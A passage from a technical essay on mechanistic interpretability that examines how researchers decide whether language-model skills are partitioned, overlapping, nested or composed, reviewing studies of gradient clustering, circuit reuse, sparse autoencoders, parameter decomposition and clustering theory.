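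A tree has a similar difficulty, because someone has to choose which division comes first. If the tree divides the samples by position and then by carrying, carrying appears on three branches. If it divides by carrying first, the tens position appears on two. Nothing about addition makes either order correct. A cover avoids the choice by letting the 2 in 0725 belong to both the tens group and the carrying group, but it doesn't show that the carry has to come before the tens digit.

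A more general structure can also describe a simpler one, since a partition is a cover whose groups don't overlap. But allowing overlap makes it easier to mistake noise for membership in a second group. Arrows between skills also need careful reading, because those in Chen and colleagues' skill graph do not indicate composition.

### Finding carries in the history of training

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra tested the addition case in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. They trained a three-layer transformer with about 9 million parameters and tracked its loss on each of 5,000 output digits from 1,250 problems. When they clustered the loss curves, the clusters largely matched the digit positions, probably because the model learned the positions at different times. But digits that received a carry made up at most 51% of any cluster. With random digits, about 47% of tens and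 hundreds digits receive a carry, so the best cluster was hardly better than a random selection.

They then split each loss curve into contributions from different directions in parameter space. Let *b* be a direction of length 1, g_x the gradient of the loss on sample *x*, and Δ the movement of the weights between two saved copies of the network. The change in the loss on *x* that comes from movement along *b* is approximately

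(b · g_x)(b · Δ)

Kangaslahti and colleagues add a second-order correction, which made little difference in practice. The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Every 200 training steps, find the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply, apart from directions already chosen. This gives 50 directions.
2. For each sample and direction, add up the contributions over training to get a curve.
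3. Drop any direction along which the average loss rose. For each remaining direction, drop the samples whose own loss rose along it, which removes nearly half of them on average.
4. Cluster the remaining curves separately for each direction.

The clustering starts afresh for each direction, so the same digit can be in a cluster of tens digits along one direction and a cluster of carries along another. Clusters along a single direction are disjoint, but those from different directions can overlap. The first direction separated the digits by position. The second produced a cluster in which 90% of the digits received a carry, and in the best cluster along any direction, 97% did. That best cluster contained about 74% of the carries, not counting samples the algorithm had rejected as outliers.

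The comparison somewhat favours the decomposed curves, because 50 directions give far more clusters to pick the best from. But this can't explain the whole improvement. The best cluster reached only 79% when the researchers used 50 individual weights instead of directions, and 66% when they kept the directions but clustered the squared gradient along each one.

Random directions did nearly as well as the carefully chosen ones, with a best cluster of 90%. This is encouraging for applying the method to larger models, where finding the most sharply curved directions takes a lot of compute. But it also makes it harder to locate carrying in any single direction. A random direction involves every weight, and it presumably picks up carrying because samples with a carry have distinctive gradients across much of the network.

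Within one direction, each sample still belongs to a single cluster, so two skills that improve along the same direction at the same time would merge. Kangaslahti and colleagues also warn that each of their directions may mix several concepts, and consider the best choice of directions an open question. In a model they trained on Wikipedia, 22 of 26 usable directions had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Ordinary text has no list of correct skills, so nobody can compute how much of a true skill such a cluster captures.

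### How many skills a token needs

Whether language resembles addition in this respect depends on how many tokens are polygenic. Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that most are, based on inspecting many individual loss curves across the Pythia models. They gave no count and described polygenicity as a spectrum, with some predictions using few quanta and others many. They also had only one training run for each model size, so some of the sudden drops that look monogenic could be noise.

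The gradient clusters contained only tokens with a loss close to zero. These tokens are by far the most common, but they contribute very little to the average loss. Most of that loss comes from tokens with losses of about 5 to 10 bits, so even a perfect clustering of the low-loss tokens would leave out most of what the models still get wrong.

The shape of a loss curve is also an imperfect guide to the number of skills. When adding 457 and 268, a model that can add the tens column but cannot tell whether there is a carry can still narrow the tens digit down to 1 or 2. Its loss falls when it learns to add and again when it learns to carry. In other problems, partial knowledge doesn't help. Someone who knows all but one of the bits in a random string can only guess whether the number of 1s is odd or even. If a prediction needs two skills and neither helps alone, the loss falls only once, when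 the model acquires the second, and the sample looks monogenic although it depends on both.

The 2023 model of scaling treats quanta as independent, but Michaud and colleagues suggested that a hierarchical dependency graph might make more sense. They also acknowledged that larger networks might learn different things, not just more of them. If their doubt about discreteness is justified, all four structures in the table are at best approximations, because each starts from a set of countable skills.

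The addition study shows that some kinds of sample improve late in training, but it does not show that they improve abruptly, so it is not clear evidence that skills are discrete. Kangaslahti and colleagues report that 36% of their decomposed clusters had a breakthrough after the average loss had levelled off, while none of the ordinary clusters did. However, they locate a breakthrough at the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a very smooth curve has such a point.

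### A composite skill that networks rarely learn alone

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) added dependencies to the earlier toy problem of computing parities. The parity of a set of bits is whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Each input has 4 control bits and 64 task bits. If one control bit is on, the answer is the parity of the four task bits assigned to it. If all four are on, the answer is the parity of all 16 assigned bits. A network could compute this by finding the four small parities and then taking the parity of those results, so the problem is a natural candidate for composition.

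They trained 40 networks on equal amounts of the four simple tasks and the composite one, and 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion samples, most of them in fewer than 200 million. They trained another 40 on the composite task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion samples. These networks had seen five times as many composite samples as any network in the mixed group, because only a fifth of the mixed samples were composite.

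Learning the composite task clearly depends on practice with the simple ones, but the trained network need not depend on them in the same way. Michaud and colleagues propose that the first hidden layer computes the small parities and the second combines them, which fits their finding that networks with two hidden layers learned the composite task faster and more often than networks with one. The shallower networks succeeded in 19 of 40 runs, or 16 of 40 when the researchers widened them to match the deeper networks' parameter count.

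But the simple tasks also helped networks with one hidden layer, which have no second layer in which to combine the results of the first. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that some of the benefit must therefore have another source. If one skill speeds up the learning of another, that is a reason to look for composition, but it doesn't establish it. Michaud and colleagues also call the task fairly contrived and leave open whether real tasks show effects of similar strength.

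### Unrelated skills in the same neurons

The same study also tested whether unrelated skills occupy different neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of parity tasks, each with three simple tasks and one composite. They then removed the neurons that mattered least to the first composite task and retrained briefly on that task alone. The retraining was too short for a network to learn the task from scratch, so any recovery meant that part of the original mechanism had survived.

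If the two families used separate neurons, removing as many neurons as the first task could tolerate should have destroyed the second. But the networks could often still recover some accuracy on the second composite task. Some neurons mattered to tasks in both families. The overlap varied widely with the random starting point of training, and some networks lost the second task completely. The tasks were equally unrelated in every run, so their logical structure did not determine whether they used separate neurons.

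The researchers separated the skills by training the networks further on the first task, with a penalty that pushed all of a neuron's weights towards zero together. They could then remove more neurons without harming the first task, and could not recover the second at any level of pruning. But the penalty had altered the networks, so this shows that the skills could be separated and does not show that they were separate in the original networks.

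Michaud and colleagues looked for a similar separation in Llama-3.2-1B, a language model from Meta, where the skill to keep was predicting Python code. They removed the parts that a gradient-based estimate rated least important for Python and compared the result with removing parts at random. The selective method was better at first, but the two did about equally well after a moderate amount of further training. In one comparison, the selectively pruned model had regained the original loss of about 1.3 nats, and the randomly pruned one was at 1.301. They see no sign of distinct Python neurons, or at least none that their method could identify.

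This is weaker evidence than the toy experiment. The comparison involved removing both neurons and entire dimensions of the running total that passes between layers. The importance estimates correlated fairly well with the measured effects of removal for neurons (0.80 on a logarithmic scale), but the correlation for dimensions was only 0.05, so choosing dimensions by these estimates is close to choosing them at random. Python prediction also probably uses many general skills, such as copying and matching brackets, so a separate set of Python neurons was never very likely. And skills that share neurons may still be separable as directions in parameter space, which pruning whole neurons cannot test.

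### Two tasks that share most of their heads

Other researchers have compared circuits for tasks they chose in advance. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied GPT-2 Medium on indirect object identification and on a task about coloured objects. A typical prompt in the second task lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil.

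The model handles the two tasks in similar steps. For names, some heads detect the name that occurs twice, *inhibition heads* signal that the model should avoid it, and *mover heads* copy the other name to the output. For colours, some heads detect that "pencil" occurs twice, *content gatherer heads* pass on which object the question concerns, and mover heads copy a colour. Of the 32 heads important in at least one task, 25 (78%) are important in both. Four belong only to the circuit for names and three only to the circuit for colours, so at the level of whole tasks the circuits overlap, and neither contains the other.

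The figure of 78% looks high beside the average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 that Rai and colleagues found for variants of a single task, but they counted edges, and two circuits can use the same head through different edges. Coarse units tend to inflate overlap. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the circuits for six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B share 17 components, 14 of which are entire MLP blocks. Two tasks that use different features in the same block will always be counted as sharing that block.

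Merullo and colleagues also chose the colour task because it seemed to need a similar strategy. They found much less overlap with other tasks. The colour circuit shared four of the 18 components in a circuit for completing a date range with a later year, and four of the 16 in a circuit for naming capital cities. In larger models, they compared the ten heads with the strongest direct effect on each task's output. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although several of the heads in GPT-2 XL had the same kind of function on both tasks.

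GPT-2 Medium always outputs one of the three listed colours, but the right one only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads are active, but they spread their attention over all the colours. In their most informative experiment, Merullo and colleagues forced these heads to attend to the two wrong colours, and did the same to a *negative mover head*, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. This raised accuracy to 93.7%.

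Much of this rise is unsurprising, because the researchers had supplied the information about which colours were wrong. It matters more that the mover heads, which nobody had altered directly, paid less attention to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as their role in the circuit for names predicted. Mover heads evidently use the output of inhibition heads in both tasks, which is composition. The study therefore shows overlap between the two tasks and composition between the steps inside a circuit, but not that either task is a step in the other.

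It is also unclear how much of the shared work is specific to these tasks. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports partial reuse of attention heads between a symbolic task and a version in ordinary language, but notes that both have yes-or-no answers. The shared heads might weigh evidence in both tasks or only help produce the answer. Both of Merullo's tasks end with copying a word from the prompt, so the overlap in mover heads may be due almost entirely to the form of the answer.

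### Joining two circuits together

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, chose tasks that are more obviously related. They trained a model with 58 million parameters on ten operations on strings of symbols. *Copy* returns the string unchanged, *echo* adds a second copy of its last symbol, *repeat* outputs the string twice, *reverse* outputs it backwards, and *swap* exchanges its first and last symbols. For each operation, they searched for a small set of individual activations that preserved the model's output when averages replaced all the others.

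Some of the circuits appear to be nested. The repeat circuit copies correctly 90% of the time, but the copy circuit cannot do the repeat task. The copy circuit is also the smallest of the ten, and most of it lies inside the others. Size may partly explain this pattern, as it may the one-way transfers between variants of a task. The largest circuit, which keeps 39% of the activations, is for an operation that puts the second of two strings first, and it also does well on all the other two-string operations.

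Average scores can make circuits look more interchangeable than they are. Mondorf and colleagues measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 means a circuit's predictions match the model's exactly. On the swap task, the copy circuit scored 0.64 over the whole output but 0.01 on the symbols where copying and swapping give different answers. Most of its score came from symbols that both operations leave in place. A comparison of addition circuits would likewise need to score the digits that receive a carry separately, because a circuit that cannot carry still gets every other digit right.

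Mondorf and colleagues then combined pairs of circuits by keeping every activation that belonged to either one:

| Task | First circuit alone | Second circuit alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | Repeat: fails | Reverse: fails | 78% |
| Copy | Repeat: 90% | Reverse: 0% | 80% |
| Reverse | Swap: 27% | Reverse: 96% | 45% |

The first row shows that a combined circuit can do something that neither of its parts can do. Repeating a string and then reversing it does not produce an echo, so this is not composition in the sense of one skill using another's output. The full model had already learned to echo, and the combined circuit may contain enough of the activations that echoing needs. Mondorf and colleagues suggest instead that adding the reverse circuit shifts the activations towards a form the model can use for echoing, but they did not test this.

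The last row is evidence against separate mechanisms. Adding the swap circuit to the reverse circuit cut accuracy on reversing by more than half. Bushnaq and colleagues require that adding unneeded parts not change a network's output, and these circuits fail that requirement. Some of the drop may come from the averages that filled in the rest of the network, because Mondorf and colleagues took these from only one of the two tasks. Their results show overlapping circuits, some of which may be nested, but don't demonstrate composition.

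### Observations that would distinguish the structures

To tell nesting from overlap, researchers need to look at the parts that two skills do not share. If the mechanism for skill B includes every part of the mechanism for skill A, some ablations should harm B without harming A, but none should harm A without harming B. If the mechanisms only overlap, both kinds of ablation should exist. In multi-digit addition, the samples for carrying and for the tens digit only partly overlap, because some tens digits receive no carry and some carries go to other columns. To find out whether the network's parts overlap in the same way, a researcher could look for one ablation that disrupts carrying in every column but leaves carry-free digits intact, and another that disrupts only the tens column.

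Ablation is less useful for telling overlap from composition, because removing a shared part harms both skills in either case. A better test is to change an intermediate result and see whether the later step responds correctly. For example, the model answers 451 + 248 with 0699. No column produces a carry, but the tens column adds up to 9. If researchers have found where the network represents the carry from the ones column, they can overwrite that state with the corresponding one from 457 + 268, where the ones column does produce a carry. They would need to do this at every position where the network uses the carry, since the model outputs the hundreds digit before the tens digit.

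If the network passes carries from column to column, the tens column becomes 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 and produces a carry into the hundreds column, so the answer should change to 0709. If the network instead computes each carry directly from the original digits, only the tens digit should change, giving 0609. In that case, the two carries might share parts, but the second would not use the first. Any other answer would suggest that the overwritten state did not represent a carry, or that it also represented something else.

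Merullo and colleagues' repair was a partial version of this test, because they altered an early step and checked that a later one responded as predicted. But they set the early heads' attention by hand. A stricter test would copy the heads' state from a prompt on which the model inhibits the right words unaided, so that the test used only signals the network produces itself.

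## How the chosen grain fixes what is found

Sorting the addition samples into four groups hides carrying, while sorting them into seven spreads it over three groups. The number of groups is one kind of *grain*, or how finely a method divides things. The other is the fineness of the units used to describe the network, such as whole attention heads, edges between components, directions in the activations or rank-one pieces of a weight matrix. The two can vary separately, so a researcher could describe each sample by the heads it uses and sort the samples into a thousand groups, or describe each by rank-one pieces and sort them into two.

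### One circuit for every prompt

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) kept the task, indirect object identification, the same and changed the grain of the units. They traced a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging over a dataset. To do this they used ACC++, a method for finding the causes of each head's attention.

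How strongly a head attends from one token to another depends on the score

x_dᵀ Ω x_s

where x_d is the network's internal state at the attending token, x_s is its state at the attended token, and Ω is a matrix built from the head's weights. Singular value decomposition splits Ω into separate channels, 64 of them per head in GPT-2 small. Each channel pairs one direction at the attending token with one direction at the attended token. The state x_d is itself the sum of what all earlier components have written there. The score is therefore a sum of many small contributions, one for each combination of an earlier component and a channel. Franco and colleagues call each of these a candidate *signal*, and trace a circuit as follows:

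1. Start with the components that directly raise the score of the right name.
2. For each head among them, estimate how much every candidate signal contributes to its attention on the token in question, allowing for the competition between tokens.
3. Remove the signals with the highest estimates, one after another, until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit.
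4. Repeat this for the heads that produced those signals, and continue back through the network.

The method needs only one forward pass per prompt and no altered prompts. But its threshold is a rule of thumb, and it does not trace the causes of an MLP block's output. In GPT-2 small, the average circuit had 85 components and 154 edges. An earlier version, which identified signals less precisely, gave 205 components and 639 edges for the same task.

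The dataset had 15 wordings, each with both orders of the names and 100 prompts per combination, which makes 3,000 prompts. Franco and colleagues kept those that the model answered correctly and described each circuit at three grains:

| Units | Possible units in GPT-2 small | Two circuits share a unit when |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 156 | the same head or MLP block appears in both |
| Edges | 10,296 | the same component influences the same head in both |
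| Edges with singular vectors | 658,944 | it does so through the same channel |

Suppose two circuits each consist of one edge between the same two heads, but through different channels. They have the same nodes and edges, but share nothing at the finest grain, which distinguishes channels.

To group the circuits, Franco and colleagues computed the Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard index) between every pair, then repeatedly merged the two groups with the smallest average distance between them. This produces a tree, and the height at which a researcher cuts it determines the number of groups, so this study involves both kinds of grain.

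### Families of circuits in three models

At the finest grain, GPT-2 small's circuits formed two clear families, one for each order of the names, with no obvious subdivision by wording. Pythia-160M's circuits formed more families, which were small and followed the wording, with little sign of a consistent division by name order. The circuits of Gemma-2 2B, an open model from Google, tended to separate by name order, but the boundary was blurred and several clusters mixed both name orders and wordings.

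The prompts, units and clustering method were the same for all three models. If the families reflected only similarities between the sentences, they should have been similar across the models. Because they differed, the grouping must depend partly on the model, although the tracing threshold may also work better for some models than for others.

Moving from nodes to edges, and then to edges with singular vectors, separated the prompt templates better. Franco and colleagues conclude that the finer information is crucial for better clustering. Their evidence is plots of the clusters, and "better" means closer to the templates they wrote. This agreement is good evidence that the finer units carry information, but it does not establish that the finest grain is right for ordinary text, where nobody knows the correct groups. Even in this study, Gemma's blurred clusters could reflect prompt details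 that the templates don't track, as Franco and colleagues suggest, or they could be noise.

To see what separated GPT-2 small's two families, they chose a representative circuit from each, the one with the smallest average distance to the rest of its family. They then added up the signals arriving at each head and compared the totals. The comparison shows that counting heads can go wrong in both directions:

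- Head 9 in layer 9 moves the right name to the output in both families, so it counts as a shared node. But the signals that reach it at the attending token point in partly opposite directions, and those at the attended token are almost unrelated.
- Head 2 in layer 3 of one circuit and head 7 in layer 4 of the other are different nodes, but they receive closely matching signals.

When the correct name comes second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that seems to mean "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes the same signal at the final "to", and the match directs the name-moving head to "Kelly". When the correct name comes first, this signal can't pick it out, and the circuit relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues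 call them suggestive. In a broader automated test, descriptions distinguished a signal's strongest examples from random text for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma.

Whether GPT-2 small has one mechanism here or two depends on whether the units are heads or signals. The model uses many of the same heads for both name orders, but looking at the signals shows two different ways of finding the name.

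Pythia's families are a weaker case for separate mechanisms. Franco and colleagues compared a circuit for "were working at the store" with one for "were commuting to the station". Most of the closely matching signals belonged to the same heads and differed only in the names and objects. The main difference was that "commuting to" adds a second "to", and one head also marks which "to" introduces the recipient. Counting these circuits as two mechanisms for finding a name seems excessive, but a clustering method that works at this grain will separate them.

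### Four languages through the same heads

The choice of units matters even more across languages. Franco and colleagues wrote 800 prompts for the same task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced them in mGPT, a multilingual model. Most heads and MLP blocks were active in all four languages, so counting nodes would suggest one shared mechanism. At the finest grain, the circuits divided first by name order and then by language within each order. In Gemma-2 2B, they divided by language but not by name order.

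The finer grain seems to detect something real in this case, because the distances between circuits followed a pattern that the researchers had not built into the prompts. Circuits were more similar between languages with more similar grammar (a correlation of 0.83 in mGPT and 0.80 in Gemma) and between languages with closer ancestry (0.88 and 0.84). But four languages give only six pairs. Related languages also share vocabulary, such as "restaurante" in both the Spanish and the Portuguese prompts, so some of the similarity may come from the words rather than from how the model finds the recipient.

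### A number of clusters set by hand

A researcher who has chosen the units still has to decide how many groups to make. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues clustered 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their gradients. They chose 400 clusters by hand and acknowledged that the right number was unclear in advance. The number matters little for browsing the clusters for interesting examples, but it matters a great deal for testing the quantization hypothesis, because the test uses the cluster sizes.

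The predicted cluster sizes come from how loss falls as models grow. Michaud and colleagues left out the seventh Pythia model, which did not fit, and across the first six, loss fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.083. Under the hypothesis, cluster size should fall with rank as a power law whose exponent is larger by 1, or 1.083, which gives a slope of about −1.08 on a log-log plot.

Each choice for the number of clusters produces a different curve, so Michaud and colleagues plotted the curves for many choices and measured the slope of their *envelope*, the outer edge the curves form together. They found a slope of −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000.

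The envelope does not depend on a single number of clusters, but it has other problems. The run whose contents the paper describes has 400 clusters, and so no cluster ranked 401st. Most of the measured range must therefore come from runs with more clusters. The clusters in this range should also be tiny. If a network had learned 1,000 quanta with the predicted frequencies, a random 10,000 samples would include about 12 that used the 100th quantum and one that used the 1,000th. Misplacing a few samples can considerably change the size of such a cluster.

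Some of the individual curves also sag in the middle and drop sharply at the end, unlike a clean power law. To find out why, Michaud and colleagues simulated 1,000 subtasks whose sizes followed a power law, representing each gradient as the centre of its subtask plus random noise. The version with 1,000 dimensions and heavy noise looked most like the language model's results, including the sag and the final drop.

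The arithmetic of that version helps explain this. Two samples have a cosine similarity of about 0.2 if they come from the same subtask and near 0 if they don't. The simulation adds 1 to every similarity before clustering, which makes these about 1.2 and 1.0. If the largest subtask has 1,000 samples and size is inversely proportional to rank, there are about 7,000 samples in total. A sample from a subtask with three members then has two links of strength 1.2 and about 7,000 of strength 1.0, so the rare subtask barely stands out. The algorithm must also return exactly the number of clusters requested. With 200 clusters for 1,000 subtasks, it has to combine many subtasks, and the cluster sizes no longer match the subtask sizes.

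Noise can produce the sag even when the underlying sizes follow a power law exactly, so the sag is not evidence against the hypothesis. For the same reason, the shape of the curves is weak evidence for it. When Michaud and colleagues varied the true exponent in the simulation from 0.8 to 1.5, the envelope followed it with errors of about 0.2. An error of that size around −1.24 allows anything from −1.04 to −1.44. The simulation also assumes discrete subtasks from the start, so it can't show whether a smoother process would produce a different envelope.

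### A merging rule with an adjustable setting

Parameter decomposition has a similar problem when someone has to decide which subcomponents belong together. Bushnaq and colleagues base their merging rule on the principle that the best grouping is the one with the shortest description. The cost of dividing the subcomponents into *k* groups is

cost = Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the number of token positions where group *i* is needed, and rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in that group. A group counts as needed at a position if at least one of its subcomponents is needed there.

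The two terms correspond to two ways of describing what the network did. The first is for a reader who already has the full list of *k* groups, so it only has to name the ones the network used, which takes log₂ k bits each. The second is for a reader who sees a single position in isolation, so it must also give the contents of each group, and it gets longer with every subcomponent. α determines how much the second description counts. Merging groups shortens the list and saves bits when their members are needed together, but it lengthens the second description whenever only one of them is needed.

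Suppose that two subcomponents are each needed at *s* positions, and that *c* is the chance that one is needed given that the other is. They are needed together at *cs* positions. The condition for merging them follows in three steps:

1. Kept apart, they cost 2s(log₂ k + α).
2. The merged group is needed wherever either of them is, which is s + s − cs = (2 − c)s positions. It contains two subcomponents, so it costs about (2 − c)s(log₂ k + 2α), if *k* is large enough to ignore the loss of one group from the list.
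3. The second cost is lower when 2α(1 − c) < c log₂ k, or

α < [c / (1 − c)] · (log₂ k) / 2

The published formula for the change in cost uses the same symbol for the positions where both groups are needed and for those where the merged group is needed. The condition follows only if the symbol has the second meaning.

With 1,000 groups, log₂ k is about 10. Setting α to 1 then merges any pair with *c* above 0.17, while setting it to 10 merges only pairs with *c* above 0.67. Two subcomponents that are each needed at 100 positions, 50 of them in common, fall between these thresholds:

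| Setting | Cost if separate | Cost if merged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 2,193 | 1,795 | One group |
| α = 10 | 3,993 | 4,495 | Two groups |

The network is the same in both rows. The threshold also depends on the number of other groups. With 10,000 groups, the thresholds fall to about 0.13 and 0.60, so a pair that stays separate in a small network might merge in a large one. Each merge also reduces *k*, so merging gets harder as a run proceeds.

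Other settings also affect the result. By default, a subcomponent counts as needed if its causal importance is above 0.01. At each step, the procedure picks a pair to merge at random, strongly favouring pairs whose merger gives the lowest value of the objective it minimises. This randomness makes an unlucky early choice less likely to fix the outcome, but two runs with the same settings could give different results. The procedure continues until everything is in one group, then goes back to the point where merging stopped reducing the objective.

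Bushnaq and colleagues seldom needed this step because they could usually interpret subcomponents individually. But a subcomponent with an understandable role may still be only a piece of a mechanism.

### A count that does not grow with capacity

The same study provides the best evidence that researchers can discover a grain instead of choosing it. Giving a method more capacity can cause feature splitting. For example, a small dictionary of features may have one feature for base64 text (data written as letters and digits), while a larger dictionary has separate features for the letters, the digits and encoded ordinary text. If features keep splitting whenever the dictionary grows, their number depends more on the method than on the network.

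Bushnaq and colleagues tested their decomposition for feature splitting by varying its capacity from half to four times the usual 38,912 subcomponents. In all four runs, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were active at least once per million tokens. Reconstruction accuracy and the number of subcomponents needed per position also stayed about the same, so worse performance does not explain the stable count.

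For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained *transcoders*, networks that learn to imitate an MLP block using a dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Nearly all the features were in use whether the dictionary had about 4,000 or about 32,000. The researchers report that the additional features were mostly splits of existing ones. They found the same contrast between available and used capacity in every other model they decomposed, including toy networks with known mechanisms and a small model trained on simple stories.

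A plausible explanation for the difference is that a transcoder can improve its results by replacing a general feature with several specialised ones, while the parameter decomposition gains little from doing so. In the decomposition, the parts that a sample does not need must be harmless at any strength, and overlapping specialists would together produce an output too large and pointed in the wrong direction.

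### Dictionaries with no natural size

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a sparse autoencoder with a large enough dictionary might find the right features in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its members have no smaller parts). The sparse autoencoders they studied included eight trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features.

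To test completeness, Leask and colleagues added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured whether the combined dictionary reconstructed the activations better. Features that pointed in a new direction usually reduced the error, so the smaller dictionary had lacked some information. Features that closely resembled existing ones usually increased the error, because the dictionary now represented the same information twice. These could replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary instead. By adding the new features and swapping in the similar ones, they gradually expanded the dictionary from 768 features to 12,288, and reconstruction improved on average at every step.

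Their division into new and similar features also depends on a threshold. They counted a feature as new if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 for GPT-2 small or 0.4 for Gemma-2 2B, values they chose after exploring the data. The threshold affects how many features count as new, but it doesn't undermine the finding that larger dictionaries contain information that smaller ones lack.

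Larger dictionaries can also combine features instead of splitting them. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might have six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, so only one is active at a time. Autoencoders are trained to keep few features active, which favours the nine combinations even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

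Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the first one's feature directions. It expressed a feature for Einstein as a combination that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This is a good reason to doubt that the original features are atomic. However, the second autoencoder's dictionary size is also a choice, and even if a vector can be written as a sum, the network may not compute it by adding those parts. The network might use the Einstein direction as a single unit when it recalls a fact about him.

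Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and recommend trying several sizes to see which suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist and suggest exploring other approaches. Two of the group, Bart Bussmann and Lee Sharkey, later worked with Bushnaq on the parameter decomposition.

Their results show that a training objective can create units that look natural to an interpreter but arise because the objective rewards having few active at once. They do not refute the stable count, because autoencoders divide activations, while the decomposition divides weights. The nine-feature solution would generally fail the decomposition's requirements, since a part for blue circles would also respond to the blue in a blue square and alter the output.

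### What a stable count can show

The decomposition's objective has preferences too, including the extra penalty that Bushnaq and colleagues place on frequently used subcomponents. If all importance scores are 0 or 1, the total penalty for a subcomponent needed at *S* positions in a batch is proportional to

S + ½ S log₂(1 + S)

For S = 1,000, the penalty is about 5,980. Two subcomponents that each cover half of those positions have a total penalty of about 5,480, which is 8% less. The objective therefore favours splitting a subcomponent by where it is used, as long as the split does not damage the reconstruction. But the requirement that unneeded parts be harmless rules out many splits. The number of active subcomponents depends on how researchers balance these terms.

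Bushnaq and colleagues say the weight on keeping few subcomponents active is typically one of the most sensitive training settings. If it is too high, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs the model badly, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once. Too little weight on the frequency penalty tends to give fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated roles. The capacity test kept the objective fixed, so it shows that the preferred solution doesn't depend on the available capacity, but not whether a different, equally reasonable objective would lead to the same solution.

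Even the number of active subcomponents depends on how "active" is defined. The main decomposition has 9,972 if the term means an average importance above one in a million, but fewer than 7,000 by the standard used in the capacity test. Both figures are counts of rank-one pieces, so a mechanism that needs a matrix of higher rank will always appear as at least two pieces. The number of groups left after merging depends on α.

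The stable count is still useful because it shows that the method doesn't simply find as many parts as it has room for, which is the main complaint against dictionaries of features. A good method should also give a stable count if a network really consists of a fixed set of parts. But a fixed objective with a single best solution would give a stable count for any network, whether or not that solution divided it into mechanisms.

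### Why no clustering rule has every desirable property

Some of the difficulty in choosing a number of groups belongs to clustering in general. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (2002), Jon Kleinberg considered rules that take the distances between points and return a division into groups. He listed three properties that such a rule should arguably have:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying all the distances by the same number does not change the groups.
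- **Richness:** every possible division is the right answer for some set of distances.
- **Consistency:** moving points in the same group closer together, and points in different groups further apart, does not change the groups.

Kleinberg proved that no rule has all three properties when there are at least two points. By richness, some set of distances makes the rule put every point in its own group, and another set makes it put all the points together. If we multiply the second set by a number so large that every distance exceeds the corresponding one in the first set, scale invariance requires the points to stay in one group. But we could also reach these new distances from the first set by moving separate groups further apart, so consistency requires every point to stay in its own group, which is a contradiction.

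A method has to give up at least one of the properties. Asking for exactly 400 clusters gives up richness, because it rules out every grouping with a different number of clusters. Cutting a tree at a fixed distance gives up scale invariance. That is a small loss for Jaccard distances, which run from 0 to 1 and have a definite meaning, but someone must still choose the distance. Giving up consistency can also be sensible. If two of four groups move far away from the other two, a method could reasonably report two groups instead of four, although consistency forbids that change.

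Ackerman and Ben-David replied in *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008) that the three properties conflict only if a rule must pick a single division. They considered measures that score every possible division. Consistency then requires only that the existing division's score does not fall when separate groups move further apart or each group tightens. Another division can still overtake it. In the argument above, the score for keeping every point separate cannot fall, but the score for putting all the points together can still be higher, so there is no contradiction. Ackerman and Ben-David showed that some measures satisfy versions of all three properties.

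This reply removes the impossibility but doesn't determine the right number of groups. Several measures can meet the conditions and still rank the same two divisions differently, so a researcher has to choose one. The theorem applies only to methods that use distances to put each sample in exactly one group. It therefore doesn't cover overlapping skills, and it doesn't apply directly to the merging rule, which uses counts. It gives reason to think that a list of distances and a few general principles will not identify a network's mechanisms, but not that networks lack mechanisms.

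### Checking a chosen grain

Since every method involves choosing a grain, a researcher can test how much the findings depend on that choice. One way is to repeat the analysis with different random seeds. For clusters of samples, a simple measure is the fraction of pairs grouped together in one run that are also together in the next. This fraction has to be compared with the level expected by chance, which is higher for coarser groupings. In the extreme case, putting all the samples in one group gives perfect agreement but no information. If the second run were unrelated to the first, about half of the pairs would stay together with two equal groups, but only about 0.24% would with 10,000 samples in 400 equal groups. Agreement of 50% is therefore no better than chance in the first case but far above chance in the second.

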